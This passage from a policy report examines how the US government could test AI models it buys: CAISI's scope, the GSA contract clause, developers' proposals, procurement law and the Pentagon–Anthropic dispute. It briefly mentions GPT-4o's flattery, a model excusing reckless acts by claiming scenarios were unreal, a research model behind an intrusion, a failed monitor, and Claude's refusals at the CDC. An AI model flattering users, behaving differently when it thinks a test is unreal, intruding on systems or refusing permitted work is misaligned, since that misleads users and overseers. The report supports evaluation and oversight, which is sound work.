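If a fifth of the tests are rerun, the chance of catching at least one false result is about 89% when there are ten, but only 36% when there are two. CAISI also can't find out by rerunning tests that the developer skipped an important one. A perfect audit of OpenAI's results would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o. CAISI should therefore choose the tests, keep some of the questions secret and run those itself.

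Automated testing can help each of these groups do more. If software halved the staff-days in every kind of test, the widest scope would need about 17 testers instead of 35. Sharing tests also helps, because one set of secret questions can serve many agencies. In July, NIST launched a platform that grades models on exclusive data in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Savings on reading transcripts are less certain, because testers still have to check the software, as the failure of Anthropic's monitor with Mythos 5 showed.

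Automated auditors and graders are AI models, often from the companies that the government is testing. A grader may make the same mistakes as a tested model from the same developer, or score answers that resemble its own more leniently. CAISI could use a grader from a different developer, but that competitor might benefit from a harsh result. It would be safer to use two graders from different companies and have a person read every transcript they disagree on and a random sample of the rest. Reading 5% of the transcripts from 8,000 runs at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours, or more than eight working days, which fits within the 80 staff-days allowed for behaviour.

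## What would developers accept, and what could the government compel?

The leading developers would probably accept tests for dangerous capabilities as a condition of federal sales. Five of them already allow such tests voluntarily, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed making them compulsory. They disagree about whether a bad result should stop a release, and they have said much less about tests of agency versions. The government could probably require tests of the products it buys, but it has a weak legal claim to test the rest of a company's work. It also has little lawful leverage over the largest developers, because federal sales are a tiny share of their revenue.

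### What a developer agrees to

A developer that agrees to testing lets the government test the model, gives the testers some form of access, and accepts whatever officials then do with the results. A company can accept one of these and refuse another.

Access for testing can mean the interface customers use, a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, or the developer's internal records. Officials might use test results to advise the developer, inform a buyer, block a sale or block a public release. The same company might welcome private advice but sue if the government published a failing result.

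Each choice of scope changes what the government has to ask for, and whom it has to ask.

| Scope | Access that testers need | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | A copy with safeguards reduced, often before release | The developer |
| Behaviour | The ordinary interface for simple scenarios, plus written reasoning and training details for a thorough test | The developer |
| Agency versions | The working system, or a copy with invented data | The agency, the integrator and sometimes the developer |
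| Retests after changes | Continuing access and early notice of updates | Whoever makes the change |

Behaviour tests can require access to a company's secrets. Anthropic used its own training records to find how rarely Mythos 5 excused reckless acts by claiming they weren't real, and outside testers would need similar records to detect such behaviour. But a developer's training methods are among its most valuable property, and a government tester may later work for a competitor.

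The developer's consent may not be enough to test versions built for agencies. Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national-security customers, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see those scores or directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could give CAISI the model as delivered, but only the Pentagon could let anyone test the system in use.

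### What the developers have said

The blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026 would not let CAISI block a model's release, whatever the compulsory evaluation found. The blueprint also includes what Khan calls a "procurement gate", so OpenAI seems to accept that a company could lose federal business over its safety record while staying free to sell to everyone else. Khan points out that the gate relies on evaluation methods that nobody has developed yet.

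OpenAI's proposed tests went beyond CAISI's remit. Companies would have to evaluate their models for loss of control and misalignment as well as for hacking and weapons, and fit each assessment to how customers would use the model. However, Khan notes that the list omits privacy, discrimination and fraud. It would not cover an error such as an assistant giving benefits claimants the wrong deadline.

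OpenAI also wants protection for what companies disclose. Companies could redact trade secrets, proprietary information and security details from their public reports, but Khan thinks those categories could cover almost anything. She suggests companies file a full version confidentially with a regulator, so officials could check whether the redactions were justified.

Anthropic's framework came out eight days after OpenAI's, with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. His proposal concerned frontier developers in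 general, whether or not they sell to agencies.

Both companies have a commercial reason to like some of these ideas. Khan compares the required audits and evaluations to a tollbooth for any startup trying to reach the frontier. A company that already has a large testing staff can meet these requirements more easily than a newcomer.

The other large developers have said less about compulsory testing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed voluntary agreements with CAISI in May, but a company can leave one if it dislikes the results. Meta is not among the five companies with agreements. In July it joined Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 200 other companies in a letter urging the government to protect open-weight models. They warned that relying on closed models "is not inherently safe" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

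Developers' consent matters much less for open-weight models, because CAISI can download them and remove the safeguards itself. But White House officials said in August that for now the government would review only closed models for security risks. A contract condition with the same limit would leave out the models easiest to test.

### How industry changed the GSA clause

The GSA clause is the best evidence of what companies will oppose, because they had several chances to object. GSA circulated a first version in January 2026, according to Letson and colleagues, and an informal draft in March. Industry criticism led GSA to extend the comment period and publish a heavily revised draft on 17 June. It received more than 75 comments on that draft by the August deadline and issued the final text in late September.

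| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Kept, without warning | Automated assessments kept |
| Suspending use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Neutral and accurate answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure them | The contractor must ensure them | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
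| Shutdown costs after a termination for cause | No cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the order |
| Outside AI suppliers | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |

The government's right to test changed least. Companies won concessions on money, responsibility for other firms' models and political neutrality, but the tests remained and the right to suspend became broader.

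The terms companies most wanted removed from GSA's March draft were the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft had neither. The ban on refusals would also have conflicted with safety testing. If CAISI had found that a model reliably refused to help with a nerve agent, the contracting agency could have treated the same result as a breach of contract.

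Many contractors sell a model that another company built. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), quoted by Will, that such contractors generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or make its developer reveal as many of the model's intermediate steps as GSA wanted. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called some duties unworkable for open-weight developers and asked for a phased timetable and lighter paperwork for smaller firms. GSA's final rule on subcontractors met part of the coalition's objection, but a testing condition would raise it again, because a reseller can't supply a model it doesn't have.

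Companies also won some protection for their secrets. GSA's March draft barred the government from disclosing contractors' confidential documents unless the law required it. The June draft added that contractors would not have to hand over source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring. Contractors would also get written notice and a chance to fix a breach of the neutrality rules before the government could terminate a contract for cause. Requiring them to provide weights for interpretability research would reopen the dispute over whether they must hand over weights at all.

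This history doesn't show that companies would accept every test. An automated set of questions put to a product the agency has already bought is about the least intrusive test there is, because it doesn't delay a release or require a special copy of the model. Even so, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, told Will that parts of the final clause could still make it harder for companies to sell to the government.

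### Whether the president could order testing outright

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school think the president has no clear power to order every developer to submit its models. Their paper *Kicking the Tires* (2026) considers three laws that a president might try to use. They quickly dismiss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 because courts would probably reject such a stretched reading of either.

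The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the more serious candidate. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Title III authorises incentives, such as loans and grants, for producing critical materials. Title VII lets the government collect information from industry, and Biden relied on the act for the testing provisions of his 2023 order. Ball and Frazier argue that Title VII exists to help run the rest of the act, for example by letting officials inspect a company's books to find weak points in a supply chain, which is a much smaller demand than making the company hand over a model.

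Their argument is convincing against a duty to hand over models, but weaker against a duty to report test results that a company already has, which looks more like a request for records. Carson proposes using the act for roughly this kind of reporting, alongside his contract condition.

Ball and Frazier prefer a voluntary window of two or three weeks before release, in which CAISI tests a model and warns the people who defend vulnerable systems. They expect developers to agree because no company wants to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping a test. But they add that officials must protect what they learn, or developers will decide that cooperating leads to leaks.

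### The president's power over purchasing

A contract condition does not need any of those three laws. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act, lets the president set policies for an "economical and efficient" system of federal purchasing. In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington let President Carter hold contractors to wage and price guidelines. The judges required a president's condition to have a "sufficiently close nexus", or connection, to cheaper or better purchasing, and found that Carter's did. In 1996 the same court struck down a Clinton order against contractors who permanently replaced strikers, because it conflicted with labour law.

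Several courts took a stricter view after Biden required federal contractors in 2021 to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. The requirement extended to employees who only shared a workplace with people doing government work. Biden's lawyers argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days and so deliver better value.

Three appeals courts kept the mandate blocked for the states and others who had sued. In August 2022, the Eleventh Circuit accepted that agencies can set standards for the work they buy, but not that the president could impose a general health rule on contractors' employees. That December, the Fifth Circuit warned that the reasoning behind the mandate would also let a president order contractors' staff to lose weight. In January 2023, the Sixth Circuit said the act covers the efficiency of the purchasing system, not that of the contractors themselves. The Ninth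 Circuit upheld the mandate in April 2023 but vacated its decision after Biden ended the mandate, and the Supreme Court never settled the disagreement.

These rulings suggest that a testing condition is safest when it concerns the product an agency is buying, as a test of an agency version does. The benefits office pays for an assistant that drafts claim decisions and wants to know whether the drafts are right. It hardly needs the president's power to test for that, because agencies routinely check whether a product meets their needs. The government also already vets AI suppliers before they can do certain work. Anthropic's clearance for top-secret projects took 18 months of checks, and Claude had to pass federal cloud-security reviews.

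There is a strong efficiency argument for testing the released model, even though it looks one step further from the purchase. If ten agencies each repeated the 200 staff-days of capability and behaviour testing that a release needs, they would use 2,000 staff-days to learn the same thing. One shared test saves the government money, which is the purpose of the Procurement Act.

That argument works better for some tests than for others. Any agency that connects a model to its network has a reason to test whether the model can hack. A parks office buying a chatbot to answer campground questions has no obvious purchasing reason to test whether it can explain how to make a pathogen. A developer could argue that the government was using the contract to regulate public safety, much as opponents of Biden's vaccine mandate for federal contractors did. The biology test may matter more to the public,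 but its legal connection to the contract is weaker.

A company's other products have the weakest connection to the contract. A condition covering an unreleased research model, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, would reach work the government isn't buying. So would Carson's proposal, which ties federal contracts to approval for public release. The developer's own servers are a partial exception. If they hold claimants' files, the agency has a good reason to ask how the developer contains dangerous experiments on the same network.

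Congress could remove most of this doubt by passing a law that requires the tests. Without one, a company that loses a sale will probably sue. Palantir has already argued that GSA has no independent power to write an AI rule for the whole government.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The largest dispute over AI contract terms so far was about how the government may use a model, not about testing. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

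On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

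The litigation has produced two opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The official justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures had been taken. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but said it could not also carry out a campaign to punish Anthropic.

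Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk in its continued use of Claude. So the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, even though Lin found the wider ban illegal.

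Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

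### How much leverage federal sales give

Direct federal sales give the government little leverage. The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic won in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, Fortune reported from a securities filing. At that rate, the agreement would bring in about 0.15% of a year's revenue. Anthropic also had civilian customers in government and sold through contractors, so its federal share was larger. But ten agreements of the same size would bring in only about 1.5%.

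What a developer will tolerate therefore depends heavily on what the test delays. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 5%, and a test holds up its public release for 30 days. At $17 billion a quarter, the delay would cost

$17 billion × (30/92) × 0.05 ≈ $277 million.

That is more than the whole two-year Pentagon agreement was worth. If the test held up only the federal purchase, a month's delay would postpone about $8 million in payments to the developer. A rational company would accept that, but it might well give up federal work to avoid a delay that also held up its other sales.

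The government's leverage varies by company. Google and Microsoft also sell agencies cloud services and office software, so they would have more to lose if the government tied those contracts to AI tests. But the condition would then be less related to the product being tested, which would weaken its legal basis. The government has the most leverage over small integrators, which may depend entirely on federal work and would agree to almost any terms, but they cannot give CAISI a version of the model without safeguards.

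The government can put more pressure on a developer by restricting contractors' use of its model than by restricting government agencies' use. Hegseth's bar on defence contractors would have forced many companies to choose between Claude and military work, and Lin found that the measures threatened to cripple Anthropic. But she also held that the bar went beyond what the law allowed.

The government also has some leverage unrelated to sales. CAISI can offer testing that uses classified knowledge, and a good result from an official tester reassures other customers. Developers also want the government's goodwill when it decides on matters such as export restrictions. These incentives probably explain the voluntary agreements better than the prospect of federal contracts does.

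The government needs the developers too. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, but he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and officials kept negotiating after the ban. By August they were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. If a demanding condition drove away one of the few companies with the strongest models, agencies would have to use weaker ones. They might also get a less careful supplier, since companies that set limits on their products may be more willing than others to give up a contract.

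Companies may also leave only part of the federal market. Some told GSA that they might have to sell to the government outside GSA contracts if the terms stayed unclear. A testing rule limited to GSA would encourage this, because a developer could avoid the test by selling directly to an agency with its own purchasing rules. Requiring the same test at every agency would remove that option.

### When a test becomes a punishment

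The Anthropic dispute should worry any developer asked to accept behaviour tests. Lin's ruling depended partly on how thin the government's record was, and an unfavourable CAISI report could have made that record much stronger. Every model misbehaves in some scenario, so an official who wanted to exclude a company could nearly always find a bad result to cite. Officials could also have cited Claude's refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and the government's lawyers repeatedly brought up the incident in court. Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or even careless, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them.

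The legal limits on purchasing power would not prevent this kind of abuse. A test for "unsolicited ideological content" is closely connected to the contract because it concerns the product the agency is buying. Protection would have to come from the condition itself or from the First Amendment, and a lawsuit can be slow. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the first designation of Anthropic within a month, but her final ruling took six months.

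Developers would have good reason to ask for several terms before agreeing. The contract could set the list of behaviours in advance and require testers to run the same scenarios on every competing model, so that officials could not single out one company's failures. It could give the developer written notice, the evidence and time to fix a problem before it lost a sale, as GSA's June draft did for breaches of its neutrality rules. It could also bar anyone in a dispute with the company from deciding whether its model had passed, as Carson proposed. Under that rule, Hegseth could still have chosen another supplier in February, but he could not have decided whether Claude had passed its tests.
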